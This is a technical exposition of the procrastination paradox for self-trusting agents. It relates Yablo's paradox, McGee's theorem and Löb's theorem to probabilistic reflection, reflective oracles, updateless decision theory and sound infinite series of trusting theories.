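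According to the note, the theory is probably inconsistent if the T-schema is unrestricted. The note therefore makes the T-schema for Tr_n conditional on n not coding a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A reply suggests the slightly stronger condition that no number up to n codes such a proof, as in Visser's series of theories. Under this condition, if ZFC were inconsistent, only finitely many of the truth predicates would have to satisfy the T-schema. The reply uses this to outline a proof that the theory is consistent if ZFC is.

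To show that the theory is unsound, the note then uses a list like Visser's, in which each S_n states that no later S_m is true by its own predicate, Tr_m. By Yablo's argument, the theory refutes every sentence on the list. But if no sentence on the list were true by its own predicate, all of them would be true. So the theory can't be right about the ordinary numbers. Here the Yablo list exposes the same kind of fault in a chain of truth predicates as the button does in a chain of theories.

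The route works in only one direction. Visser's theories are written in the language of arithmetic, which by Tarski's theorem can't define its own truth predicate, so no theory can express that everything the next one proves is true. Its trust in the next theory consists only of a separate statement, "if T_(n+1) proves φ, then φ", for each sentence φ. The button argument needs just one of these statements for each agent.

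### Löb's theorem on both sides

Löb's theorem is the reason why agents can't all use one theory and trust it. It also lies behind a well-known limit on theories of truth, which McGee proved in 1985. His theorem is that a theory containing a little arithmetic is ω-inconsistent if it meets four conditions:

- Whenever it proves φ, it also proves that φ is true.
- It proves that if "if φ, then ψ" is true and φ is true, then ψ is true.
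- It proves that no sentence is true together with its negation.
- It proves that if F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all true, then "for every x, F(x)" is true.

McGee's proof uses a series of sentences. The first, M_0, is "Some sentence in this series is not true", and each M_(k+1) is "M_k is true". Suppose M_0 fails. Then every sentence in the series is true, so by the fourth condition the generalisation "every sentence in this series is true" is also true. But this generalisation is the negation of M_0, and M_0 is true because it is in the series. The third condition rules out a sentence and its negation both being true, so the theory proves M_0. By the first condition, it then proves that M_0 is true, that M_1 is true, and so on, although M_0 states that some sentence in the series is not true.

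This outcome has the same form as the agents' failure, with true sentences in place of waiting agents.

Stern (2018), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, derives the theorem from Löb's. Call a sentence ω-true if it is true, it is true that it is true, and so on without end. The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on only three facts about provability:

- If a theory proves φ, it proves that φ is provable.
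- If "if φ, then ψ" and φ are both provable, so is ψ.
- If φ is provable, it is provable that φ is provable.

Stern shows that ω-truth has all three properties if we allow the ω-rule, which infers a generalisation from its infinitely many instances. This doesn't require the third condition in McGee's theorem. Löb's theorem therefore holds for ω-truth as well, so a theory that proves "if φ is ω-true, then φ" also proves φ.

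Let φ be "0 = 1". The theory proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it proves that "0 ≠ 1" is true, and by McGee's third condition it proves that "0 = 1" is not true. The conditional "if '0 = 1' is ω-true, then 0 = 1" therefore holds trivially. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves 0 = 1 using the ω-rule, and Stern obtains McGee's result as a corollary. Leitgeb had made essentially the same point in 2001.

Pakhomov and Walsh had already traced the failure of a chain of trusting theories to Gödel's second theorem, a special case of Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem therefore limits both the agents and the theories of truth. But the connection depends on McGee's series, not Yablo's list. M_0 is about a series that contains M_0, whereas no Yablo sentence is about itself.

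### A wording that removes the paradox

The translation depends on how we say "a later agent will press". We could also say it recursively:

- R_n: agent n + 1 presses, or R_(n+1) is true.

R_n unfolds into "agent n + 1 presses, or agent n + 2 presses, or ..." without end, so it seems to mean the same as E_n. But if nobody presses, R_n amounts to "R_(n+1) is true", which gives Kripke's harmless chain of sentences P_n, each stating that the next is true. All the R_n can then be false, as they should be, but they can also all be true. In that case, by the T-schema, the statement that the button will be pressed would be true at every step, although nobody ever presses it.

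If the agents follow their usual rule with R_n in place of E_n, agent n + 1 presses exactly when R_(n+1) is not true. R_n then becomes "R_(n+1) is not true, or R_(n+1) is true", which holds whatever value R_(n+1) has. So every R_n is true, and the paradox is gone. But each agent waits because its R_n is true, so the button is still not pressed. Revision reaches this outcome after one step and stays there.

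E_n avoids this because "for some k" requires an actual agent who presses, and deferring alone can't supply one. The trusting theories met this requirement only formally, with an agent whose number is unreachable. The recursive wording is true on the ordinary numbers without such an agent, but it no longer expresses what the agents want.

The online note *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* uses a recursion of this kind. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program can itself consult the oracle. Program A_i outputs agent i's decision, and program B_i is meant to output whether agent i or a later agent presses. B_i is defined as "A_i or B_(i+1)". Agent i must press if the probability that B_(i+1) outputs 1 is below 1, and may press or not if that probability is 1.

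If B_i were less than certain to output 1, B_(i+1) would be too, since B_i outputs 1 whenever B_(i+1) does. Agent i would then have to press, which would make B_i certain to output 1, a contradiction. So every B_i outputs 1 with certainty, which means that no agent has to press.

This is the chain of sentences P_n with one of its two solutions removed. If nobody presses, the recursion alone would allow every B_i to output 0 or every B_i to output 1. The agents' rule excludes the all-0 solution, which would have been the correct one. The complaint about a missing base case fits this version well, though it was wrong about the proof in the trusting theories.

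### Gods, chocolates and players

Other puzzles about agents contain Yablo's condition without any theories or proofs. José Benardete devised the oldest in the 1960s. Alice walks towards a point A and will go on past it unless something stops her. One god intends to put up a barrier half a metre past A if she gets that far, a second god a quarter of a metre past A, a third an eighth, and so on without end. Gods with higher numbers guard the points she reaches first, so if only barriers can stop her, each god acts exactly when no god with a higher number has acted, which is the condition A_n satisfies.

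Alice can't get any distance past A, because a barrier would already have stopped her. So she halts at A, but then no god has put up a barrier. The Oxford University Press blog post *A Yabloesque variant of the Bernardete Paradox* (2015) adds a version that includes the Yablo list. Each god merely says "Everything the other gods have said so far is false" if Alice reaches that god's point, and Alice stops as soon as she hears a paradox. Again she halts at A, before any god has spoken.

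One reader of the post replied that we have no reason to think only a wall can stop her, and that the story proves an infinite collection of hypothetical walls can do it too. Even if that is right about walking, the same reply doesn't work for the button, because if no agent presses it, their readiness to press it doesn't count as a press.

Bacon's *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* describes a puzzle in which one person decides every day whether to press a button, and there was no first day. Pressing earns a chocolate if the button has never been pressed before. Rule 1 is to take the chocolate whenever it is on offer, and rule 2 is not to press if the button has been pressed before. Each rule seems sensible, but nobody can have followed both every day. A person who never pressed broke rule 1 every day. A person who pressed on some day broke rule 2 if they had pressed before. If they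 had not, a chocolate was also on offer the day before, and they broke rule 1 by not taking it.

If we number the days backwards from today, "the button is pressed on day n" satisfies the same condition as A_n. But Bacon's decision-maker looks back at past days, whereas the agents look ahead. Someone who knows the past can't be mistaken about whether the button has been pressed, so it can't happen that everyone waits because of a false belief. Instead, we have to give up the assumption that a person could act rationally on every day.

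Bacon argued in 2011 that this doesn't make rational beings impossible. Someone who never faces the whole infinite series can still be disposed to choose rationally in any one of the decisions. This claim again holds in each case but not in all cases together. It helps the designers of the agents less, because they want their rule to work however long the chain turns out to be.

Game theorists have a version about beliefs. In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler asked whether Ann can believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. An assumption here is a player's strongest belief. Whether or not Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, a contradiction follows. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, extends this to two infinite series of players. Each Ann believes that her Bob assumes that every later Ann believes that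 her own Bob's assumption is wrong.

Karimi's informal argument is weak where it moves from "Ann does not believe that the assumption is wrong" to "Ann believes that it is right", because Ann may have no opinion. The formal version replaces the two series with a single Ann and a single Bob at infinitely many moments, much as we split one procrastinating agent into many. At every moment, Ann believes that Bob assumes that at every later moment she will believe his assumption is wrong. Karimi proves that no model contains such a pair.

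The definitions show why, without the weak step. In these models, Bob's assumption depends only on which of Ann's possible states he leaves open, and she believes that his assumption is wrong if she is sure that he has ruled out the state she is in. Given what she believes about him, he leaves her state open exactly when she will believe at every later moment that his assumption is wrong. So she believes now that his assumption is wrong exactly when there is a later moment when she doesn't believe this. This has the same structure as Sorensen's queue, with moments in place of students. No model can contain it, because the moments are ordered like the natural numbers.

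## Do agents that reason with probabilities press the button?

Agents that act on probabilities can still fail to press the button. In the two main systems that let probabilities refer to themselves, every agent can be confident that a later one will press it, even though none ever does. Such agents had seemed able to trust their successors and still get the button pressed, because they escape Löb's theorem, which limits how far agents that act only on proofs can trust one another.

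### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

*Understanding Trust* credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, who asked in 2013 what happens to Löb's theorem if we replace "φ is provable" with "φ is very probable". The usual proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that reads "if L is provable, then φ". Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable, and these two facts give a proof of φ. Since the theory proves that φ holds if φ is provable, φ holds. We have now proved "if L is provable, then φ", which is L itself. So L is provable, and φ follows.

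For the probabilistic version, let L be "if P(L) is at least 0.9, then φ". The proof has to get from "P(L) is at least 0.9" to near-certainty that this is so. But the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors never gives certainty about an exact bound. If P(L) is 0.9, the system can be certain only of something slightly weaker, such as "P(L) is above 0.899", which doesn't meet the condition in L. Starting from a slightly higher probability, we can show "if P(L) is at least 0.901, then φ", but this is weaker than L, so the proof can't continue. A smaller margin doesn't help, because any margin above zero leaves a gap.

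This only blocks the usual proof, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem. Let φ be "0 = 1", which has probability 0. By the reflection principle, "P(0 = 1) is below 0.5" has probability 1. So "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1" also has probability 1, because its condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, 0 = 1 would have to be probable too, but its probability is 0.

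So the system can be certain that it does not believe a contradiction, which no consistent theory of the usual kind can prove about itself. Armstrong concluded that two identical systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. Unlike the trusting theories, a chain of such agents wouldn't have to get weaker at each step. He added that the agents would need probabilities they can compute, which is itself a hard problem.

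### Confident agents that still wait

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions Fallenstein's short technical report "Procrastination in probabilistic logic". According to Fallenstein and Soares, the report shows that the system of Christiano and his co-authors is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

We can derive a result of this kind from coherence and the reflection principle alone. Let agent n press exactly when P(E_n) is below some threshold c, where E_n again states that some later agent presses. A threshold of 0.99 would suit an agent for which pressing costs one hundredth of what the press is worth. E_n then amounts to "for some k greater than n, P(E_k) < c", and the argument runs as follows:

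1. E_(n+1) implies E_n, so by coherence P(E_n) is at least as high as P(E_(n+1)).
2. Suppose P(E_(n+1)) is at least c. By line 1, P(E_n) is at least c too.
3. Suppose P(E_(n+1)) is below c. By the reflection principle, the statement "P(E_(n+1)) < c" has probability 1. This statement means that agent n + 1 presses, so P(E_n) is 1.
4. Either way, P(E_n) is at least c, so agent n waits.

This holds for every n, so no agent presses the button. The proof has the same two cases as the proof for trusting theories, but it doesn't need the trust schema, because all the agents share one assignment of probabilities, so agent n is at least as confident of a later press as its successor is.

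Margins of error don't help here, because the argument works for any rational threshold above 0 and up to 1. Requiring the limit condition for these sentences wouldn't help either. Under that condition, the probability of "some later agent presses" is the limit of the probabilities for longer and longer finite stretches of agents. If every P(E_k) were above c, each statement "agent k presses" would have probability 0, and by the limit condition E_n would have probability 0 too. So from some agent onwards P(E_k) would have to be exactly c. Since that isn't below c, the agents would still wait, 99% confident that a later agent will press, and none ever would.

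In a finite chain, the same agents do get the button pressed. The last agent assigns probability 0 to a later press, so it presses. All the earlier agents wait because they are certain that it will.

One suggested repair is to weaken the reflection principle so that it can't make an agent more than, say, 98% confident that a later agent will press. Line 3 then fails for agents with a threshold of 0.99, and they may press. But in a finite chain, the agent before the last could be at most 98% sure that its successor will press, so it would press too, like the agents that use PA. The repair seems to bring back the Löbian obstacle in a milder form. *Vingean Reflection* leaves open whether the unrepaired system overcomes that obstacle.

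### Believing in one's own reflection principle

The reflection principle is an outer principle, meaning that it describes P from outside. An agent that wants to reason about its successors in general needs to believe something like it. Let R be the statement that P is coherent and that, for all φ, a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b". R is called an inner reflection principle because P itself assigns it a probability. However, no coherent P that satisfies the outer principle gives R a positive probability.

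To prove this, let D be the sentence "R holds, and P(D) = 0".

1. Suppose that R holds and P(D) is above 0. By R, "P(D) > 0" has probability 1. This contradicts D, so P(D) is 0 after all. So if R holds, P(D) is 0.
2. It follows that R implies D. Since D also implies R, the two have the same probability.
3. Suppose that P(R) is above 0. Then P(D) is above 0, and by the outer principle "P(D) > 0" has probability 1. As in line 1, P(D) is then 0, which is a contradiction.

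The theorem rules out a plan that Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein had been working on. They hoped to find an assignment that gives its own reflection principle a positive probability, however small. One could then condition on the principle to get an assignment that accepts it, and repeat this to gain more and more self-knowledge, but conditioning on something with probability 0 is undefined.

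The theorem does not rule out trust in particular cases. For any one sentence φ, any bounds a and b, and any margin, such as 0.001, P gives probability 1 to the statement "If P(φ) is between a and b, then P gives more than 99.9% probability to P(φ) being between a − 0.001 and b + 0.001." If this statement had a lower probability, "P(φ) is between a and b" would have positive probability, so by the outer principle P(φ) would lie between a and b or equal one of them. The outer principle would then give probability 1 to P(φ) being within the wider bounds, and applying it again would give probability 1 to that claim being more than 99.9% probable. The statement would therefore have probability 1, contradicting the assumption that it had a lower one.

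The agent can therefore be sure of each instance with a margin, one sentence at a time. Fallenstein recalled that Christiano had a proof that the general statement also fails for small enough margins, but did not remember the details. This does not affect the argument about the button above, which concerns one statement per agent and never uses R.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

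Reflective oracles are a second way to let agents reason about copies of themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them for game theory. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. If each player is a program that can work out what the other will do, no outcome is consistent, because the player about to lose would switch.

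A reflective oracle takes a program M and a number p, and answers the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may use random coin tosses, and it may consult the same oracle. For every program that is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, the oracle has to obey two conditions:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.

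If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, or at random. This freedom allows such an oracle to exist. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong, but the oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet the conditions for all such programs.

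They also build agents from the oracle. To choose between actions 1 and 0, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability one half plus half the amount by which action 1's expected utility exceeds action 0's. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If action 1 is worth 1 and action 0 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, so the agent may take either action. When several such agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

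### Nobody has to press

In Taylor's version of the button problem, program A_i gives agent i's decision, and program B_i, defined as "A_i or B_(i+1)", is meant to cover agent i and all later agents. A_i queries the oracle on whether B_(i+1) outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1, and agent i presses if the answer is no. No probability is greater than 1, but the oracle may still answer yes or no in a tie, when B_(i+1) is certain to output 1. If the probability is lower, the oracle has to answer no.

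B_i can't run A_i and then B_(i+1), because B_(i+1) would run B_(i+2), and so on without end. Instead, it queries the oracle on whether the probability of "A_i or B_(i+1)" is above one half, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. On tails, it repeats the process with a threshold of three quarters if the answer was yes, or one quarter if it was no. Each further round gives another binary digit of the probability, so B_i outputs 1 with exactly that probability, and it stops after two tosses on average.

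Write a_i and b_i for the probabilities that A_i and B_i output 1. The definition of B_i gives

b_i = a_i + (1 − a_i) · b_(i+1).

Every b_i must be 1, because if it were lower, agent i would have to press, which would make b_i equal to 1. Since b_(i+1) is also 1, the equation holds for any value of a_i, and the oracle's conditions don't restrict a_i either. So it is possible that all the agents press, that only every third one does, or that none do.

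We get a complete oracle under which no agent presses the button by letting it answer yes to every question about the programs B_i and "A_i or B_(i+1)". These programs consult the oracle only about one another, so the answers are self-consistent. The existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues then lets us extend the oracle to all other questions without changing these answers.

The problem comes from the recursive definition of B_i, which refers to B_(i+1) and never requires any agent to press. Suppose instead that b_i had to be the real probability that agent i or a later agent presses. The argument above would still show that every b_i is 1, but a press would then be certain. The agents could achieve this in many ways. For instance, each could toss a fair coin to decide whether to press, and would be right that a later agent will press.

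Agents that sometimes act against their own judgement would also be safe. Some models of imperfect rationality give every action a positive probability. If each agent has at least a 1% chance of pressing whatever it believes, the chance that none of the first thousand presses is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps shrinking as the chain gets longer.

We can't force the correct reading by making B_i search for a press. A program that ran A_i, A_(i+1) and so on until one of them output 1 would never halt if no agent pressed. The oracle's conditions apply only to programs that are certain to halt, so the oracle could again answer yes, and every agent would wait.

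In the system of Christiano and his co-authors, the goal isn't recursive. E_n is the statement that some later agent presses the button, and the agents still wait. This failure is similar to the one about oracles, but rewording the goal could fix at most the oracle one.

The oracle is also a strong idealisation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers but cannot compute how close its current guesses are. According to the paper, the assumption that all the players use the same oracle is harder to justify. Agents in a chain, however, could inherit the same oracle from their predecessors.

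### Goals without a jump at "never"

Fallenstein suggested allowing only continuous utility functions, so that what happens late enough has little effect on the total. The button goal's utility function is not continuous. A press is worth 1 whether it happens at step 10 or at step 1,000,000. The later the press, the longer the history matches the one in which nobody ever presses, yet that history is worth 0.

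If the reward halves at each step, a press at step 0 is worth 1, at step 10 about 0.001, and at step 20 about 0.000001. These values approach 0, which is also the value of never pressing, so there is no jump at the limit. Waiting always loses at least half the value, so an agent presses even if it is certain that its successor will.

Halving also repairs the recursion. We change B_i so that, if agent i doesn't press, B_i outputs 1 with half the probability that B_(i+1) does. If nobody presses, b_(i+1) is twice b_i for every i. If any b_i were positive, the values after it would keep doubling and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. So if nobody presses, every b_i is 0, which is correct, and this rules out the false solution in which every b_i is 1.

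A utility function can be continuous even if early agents lose nothing by waiting. Suppose that a press is worth 1 at any step up to 100 and that the reward halves at each step after that. Agents 0 to 99 may all wait, but agent 100 would lose half the value by waiting. Although the chain has no last agent, this utility function therefore makes agent 100 press if nobody has done so before.

Taylor doubts such functions because they would count a long-lived civilisation as almost as good as an everlasting one. This problem arises even with mild discounting. If each step is worth half as much as the one before, ten good steps provide 99.9% of the value of an endless good future. If each step is worth only 1% less, it takes about 690 steps. Any discounting at a constant rate eventually reaches a point after which later steps add almost no value, though slower discounting reaches it later.

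### Expected-utility agents that endorse themselves

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on agents that approve of similar successors, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, left open what decision rule a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities. Demski and colleagues take up this problem for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that a design "tiles" if an agent with that design does not want to change it.

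The agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent judges an action by the probabilities it had before learning which situation it is in. An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses the action for each situation separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, which specifies an action for every situation the agent might meet.

The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately if the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent fixes every choice in advance with a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

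UDT 1.0 does have to, and it can go wrong. Suppose that an agent has to choose a green or a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other choice is red with a probability above two thirds, red has the higher expected value, although green twice would be best. Such an agent would gain by rewiring itself. The main theorem therefore makes five assumptions:

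- Each self-modification changes exactly one other choice, and can't force further self-modifications.
- Forcing a choice is worth exactly as much as making the same choice freely.
- When the agent supposes only that its other choice will be part of the best combination, it expects at least as much as it would from that combination spelled out.
- The best choice in one situation is still the best when the agent also acts well in another.
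- The agent knows that it will follow its own decision rule, though not what the rule will recommend.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent approves of its later choices without predicting them, as the Vingean principle requires. Demski and colleagues admit that the third assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They add that the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which the system of Christiano and colleagues could supply, but that this system is impractical to compute.

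None of this rules out endless delay. Suppose an agent using UDT 1.0 faces the original button, with no discounting, and treats each of its later choices as a fair coin toss because it can't predict how it will break ties. The agent is then certain that the button will be pressed at some step, whatever it does now, so pressing and waiting both have expected utility 1. If it breaks every tie by waiting, it never presses the button.

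This agent can satisfy all five assumptions. Every expected utility in them is 1, so the comparisons hold trivially as long as the agent breaks all ties in the same way. The theorem's conclusion holds too. The agent endorses its later selves, even though they all wait. It could install a timer that forces a press at step 100, but it sees no gain in this because it already expects a utility of 1.

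The same agent would press if there were only finitely many steps. With ten other steps, waiting would leave a 1 in 1,024 chance that it never presses, so pressing would be strictly better. UDT 1.1 would avoid the delay even with infinitely many steps, as long as it can compare complete policies, because "never press" is then one of the policies and has utility 0. But UDT 1.1 is the version of UDT that doesn't have to trust its later decisions.

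*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the third assumption with one that allows an error. If the agent's expectation falls short by at most some amount, no self-modification looks better by more than that amount. When an agent faces a decision repeatedly and checks promised rewards against the ones it receives, its average error shrinks towards zero. This kind of learning does not correct the agent's false belief about its own behaviour in the undiscounted button problem. A later press is still possible at every step, so the agent never receives or misses a reward that would show it was wrong to wait.

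## Which infinite chains of trust are sound?

An infinite series of theories can be sound if each theory trusts the next only about certain kinds of statement. If each theory fully trusts the next, then by the procrastination theorem every theory in the series proves something false. It is safe for each theory to trust only that the next is consistent, and this is enough for an agent whose goal is that something bad never happens. A sound series can allow slightly more trust than this, but not much more.

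### Ladders with a bottom

The simplest sound arrangement is the finite ladder of theories that starts from ZFC, where each theory trusts the one below it. According to Fallenstein and Soares, every theory on the ladder is consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite number whose existence is also usually assumed in proofs that ZFC is consistent. But an agent can rewrite itself only as many times as there are levels below it.

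A chain that starts above all the finite levels still has to end. Let T_ω be the theory that combines all the finite levels. An agent that uses T_ω can trust a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one, and only finitely many levels lie below it. A chain that starts at any level numbered by an ordinal also ends, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each step down also reduces what an agent can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new heads after each cut. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, and it can prove that it has a proof for every height, but it can't prove the general statement. A theory one level above PA can, if its trust schema covers statements with a blank for a number. From "for every h, PA proves that the player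 beats hydras of height h", it infers "for every h, the player beats hydras of height h". When an agent that uses this theory hands over to a successor that uses PA, the successor can't prove the result.

Agents can't avoid an end to the chain by trusting each other in a circle either. Łełyk and Walsh point out that if T_0 proved T_1 consistent, T_1 proved T_2 consistent, and so on back to T_0, then combining these proofs would give a proof in T_0 of its own consistency.

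### An infinite series of sound theories

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found an infinite series that works. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The series is:

- T_n is PA plus the axiom "if ψ(n), then T_(n+1) is consistent".

Each theory in the series is defined in terms of the next, and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a result by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories satisfies such a definition.

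If ZFC is consistent, each theory proves that the next is consistent. For any particular n, PA proves by calculation that n doesn't code a contradiction in ZFC. So T_n proves ψ(n), and from this and its extra axiom it proves that T_(n+1) is consistent.

The proof that T_0 is consistent follows the one for Visser's series, with ZFC in place of ZF. If n were the first number to code a contradiction in ZFC, the extra axiom of T_n would add nothing to PA. T_(n−1) would then be equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", T_(n−2) to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T_0. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent. By the same use of Gödel's second theorem, T_0 is therefore consistent if ZFC is.

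The later theories are consistent too, since if T_(n+1) were inconsistent, T_n would prove both that it is and that it isn't.

The theories are therefore sound. The only axiom of T_n that PA lacks is true because T_(n+1) is consistent. Visser's theories contain a similar condition but add the full trust schema, some instances of which are false.

### What the condition is for

The condition ψ(n) is true for every n, but without it all the theories would be inconsistent. PA could then prove, as a single statement, that every T_n proves the consistency of T_(n+1), and a contradiction would follow by Löb's theorem.

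1. Suppose that PA proves I. Every T_n extends PA, so it proves that T_(n+1) is inconsistent. It also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, so T_n is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so I is true.
2. PA can carry out step 1, so it proves "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.
3. By step 1, every theory in the series is therefore inconsistent.

With this condition, PA can prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, but not "for every n, ψ(n)", because that would mean proving ZFC consistent. Step 1 then fails, because PA can no longer prove that every theory proves the next one consistent. So the series stays consistent for much the same reason as the Yablo list does when each sentence has its own instance of the T-schema.

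ZFC is not essential here. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) could instead be the statement that n doesn't code a contradiction in T_0 itself. The theories are then consistent if PA, PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on through all the finite levels, are each consistent.

As in any such series, the theories get strictly weaker, since T_(n+1) can't prove its own consistency, but they don't lose strength in the way the ladder does. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly the limit on the length of the orderings it can prove to be well-orderings. Each theory in Fallenstein's series proves everything the next one does, so these ordinals never rise. Since ordinals can't keep falling forever, they are all the same from some point on. An agent that starts with a theory from that point on can have any number of successors of similar mathematical strength.

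### Goals that can only fail at a definite time

Trusting the next theory to be consistent is equivalent to trusting it about Π1 statements. PA proves that no consistent extension of PA proves a false Π1 statement. Since T_n also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, it can infer any Π1 statement φ from a proof of φ in T_(n+1). Conversely, "0 = 1" is a Π1 statement, so trust in Π1 statements includes trust in consistency.

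Let G be the goal "for every t, the world is not destroyed before time t". Agent n + 1 takes an action b only if T_(n+1) proves "if I take b, then G". This conditional is a Π1 statement if finite calculations can determine whether the world still exists at time t and whether the agent takes b. Agent n can therefore reason that whichever action its successor takes, the corresponding conditional is true, so G will hold. This reasoning satisfies the Vingean principle because agent n doesn't have to predict the action.

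If G fails, a finite record of events up to the failure proves it. A finite record can also prove that the button goal has been met, but not that it has failed, because someone might still press the button later. Computer scientists call goals like G safety properties and goals like the button goal liveness properties.

For a safety property, the theories don't need to be sound. Visser's theories wrongly prove that ZF is inconsistent, but they are consistent extensions of PA, so they can't prove a false Π1 statement. An agent that uses one of them would protect the world as reliably as an agent that uses a sound theory.

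In the button example, an agent that trusts its successor only to be consistent can't infer E_(n+1) from its successor's proof of it. As far as the agent knows, its successor's theory could be like U, which is consistent but proves a false Σ1 statement. The button still gets pressed, because if only finitely many agents pressed it, every later agent would be waiting because of a proof of a false statement, and sound theories have no such proofs. Trusting only consistency is a drawback for goals such as "find a cure for this disease at some time", where the agent may have good reason to leave the work to a more capable successor but can't justify this by trusting the successor's proofs.

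In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin makes a related proposal for programming languages in which a program can modify itself while running. If each modification has to carry a proof, one can still prove properties of the whole system. Here too, it matters whether the property is about what never happens or what eventually happens.

### Comparing discounted futures

Many goals can be achieved to different degrees. Fallenstein and Soares show that trust in Π1 statements can also support comparisons of expected utility if the agent discounts the future. Suppose the expected utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step t has a weight, with the weights summing to a finite number c. The agent takes a proposed action if it has a proof that the action's total weighted utility is at least that of its fallback action.

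This statement compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to a statement about finite ones:

- For all s and r, the action's utility through step s, plus all the weight after step s, is at least the fallback's utility through step r.

The first quantity in the inequality is the most that the action could still be worth, given its first s steps. The second is the least that the fallback could be worth, given its first r steps. If the action is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds for all s and r. If the fallback is better, the inequality fails once s and r are large enough that the steps not yet counted matter less than the difference in value. If the utilities, the weights and c are all fractions that a program can compute, each inequality can be checked by a finite calculation, and the whole comparison is a Π1 statement.

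Suppose, for example, that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that each step has utility 1 once someone has pressed the button and 0 before that. Pressing at step 0 is worth 1 in total, and the first two steps alone contribute 3/4. An agent that waits gets nothing at step 0 and at most 1/2 from the remaining steps. PA can prove that pressing is worth more, so no consistent extension of PA can prove that waiting is at least as good, and the agent presses.

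Without discounting, an infinite amount of weight would remain after every step, so no finite calculation could refute the claim that waiting is as good. The wording "at least as good" also matters, because "strictly better" is a Σ1 statement, meaning that a finite calculation can confirm it if it is true. An agent that trusts its successor only to be consistent can't rely on the successor's proof of such a statement.

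### How much trust can a sound series have?

Logicians knew about series like Fallenstein's long before anyone applied them to agents. Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could list an infinite series of theories, each proving the next consistent. As Łełyk and Walsh report, Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that it can, even if every theory must be a sound extension of PA.

Fallenstein's series is an example. The other half of their theorem rules out such a series if PA proves in a single statement that every theory proves the next consistent. The three-step argument about I is a proof of this half. Fallenstein's series doesn't conflict with it because PA can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once.

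The next question is whether a sound series can include more trust. If a theory's Σ1 theorems are all true, so are its Π2 theorems, which have the form "for every x, some y passes this check". Such a theorem implies a Σ1 statement for each particular x, and these are all true. For the same reason, trust in Σ2 statements includes trust in Π3 statements. The results for series of extensions of PA are:

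| Each theory trusts the next about | Can a computer list an infinite sound series? |
|---|---|
| Π1 statements | yes |
| Σ1 and Π2 statements | yes |
| Σ2 and Π3 statements | no |
| all arithmetical statements | no |

*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* proves the negative result for Σ2 statements and constructs a series with trust in Π2 statements. Every Π2 statement the theories in that series prove is true, but the theories aren't fully sound. Each falsely states that a certain part of arithmetic proves a false Σ1 statement. The code of the supposed proof must be an unreachable number, which the series uses to count down how much trust is left.

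A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids the false statement. If we start from PA, it gives this series:

- If no number up to n codes a proof of a false Σ1 statement in a certain stronger theory, T_n is PA plus "T_(n+1) is right about Σ1 statements".
- Otherwise, T_n is just PA.

The stronger theory proves no false Σ1 statements, so the second case never arises. Łełyk and Walsh show that every theory in the series proves only true Σ1 statements. The added axioms are therefore true, so the theories are fully sound.

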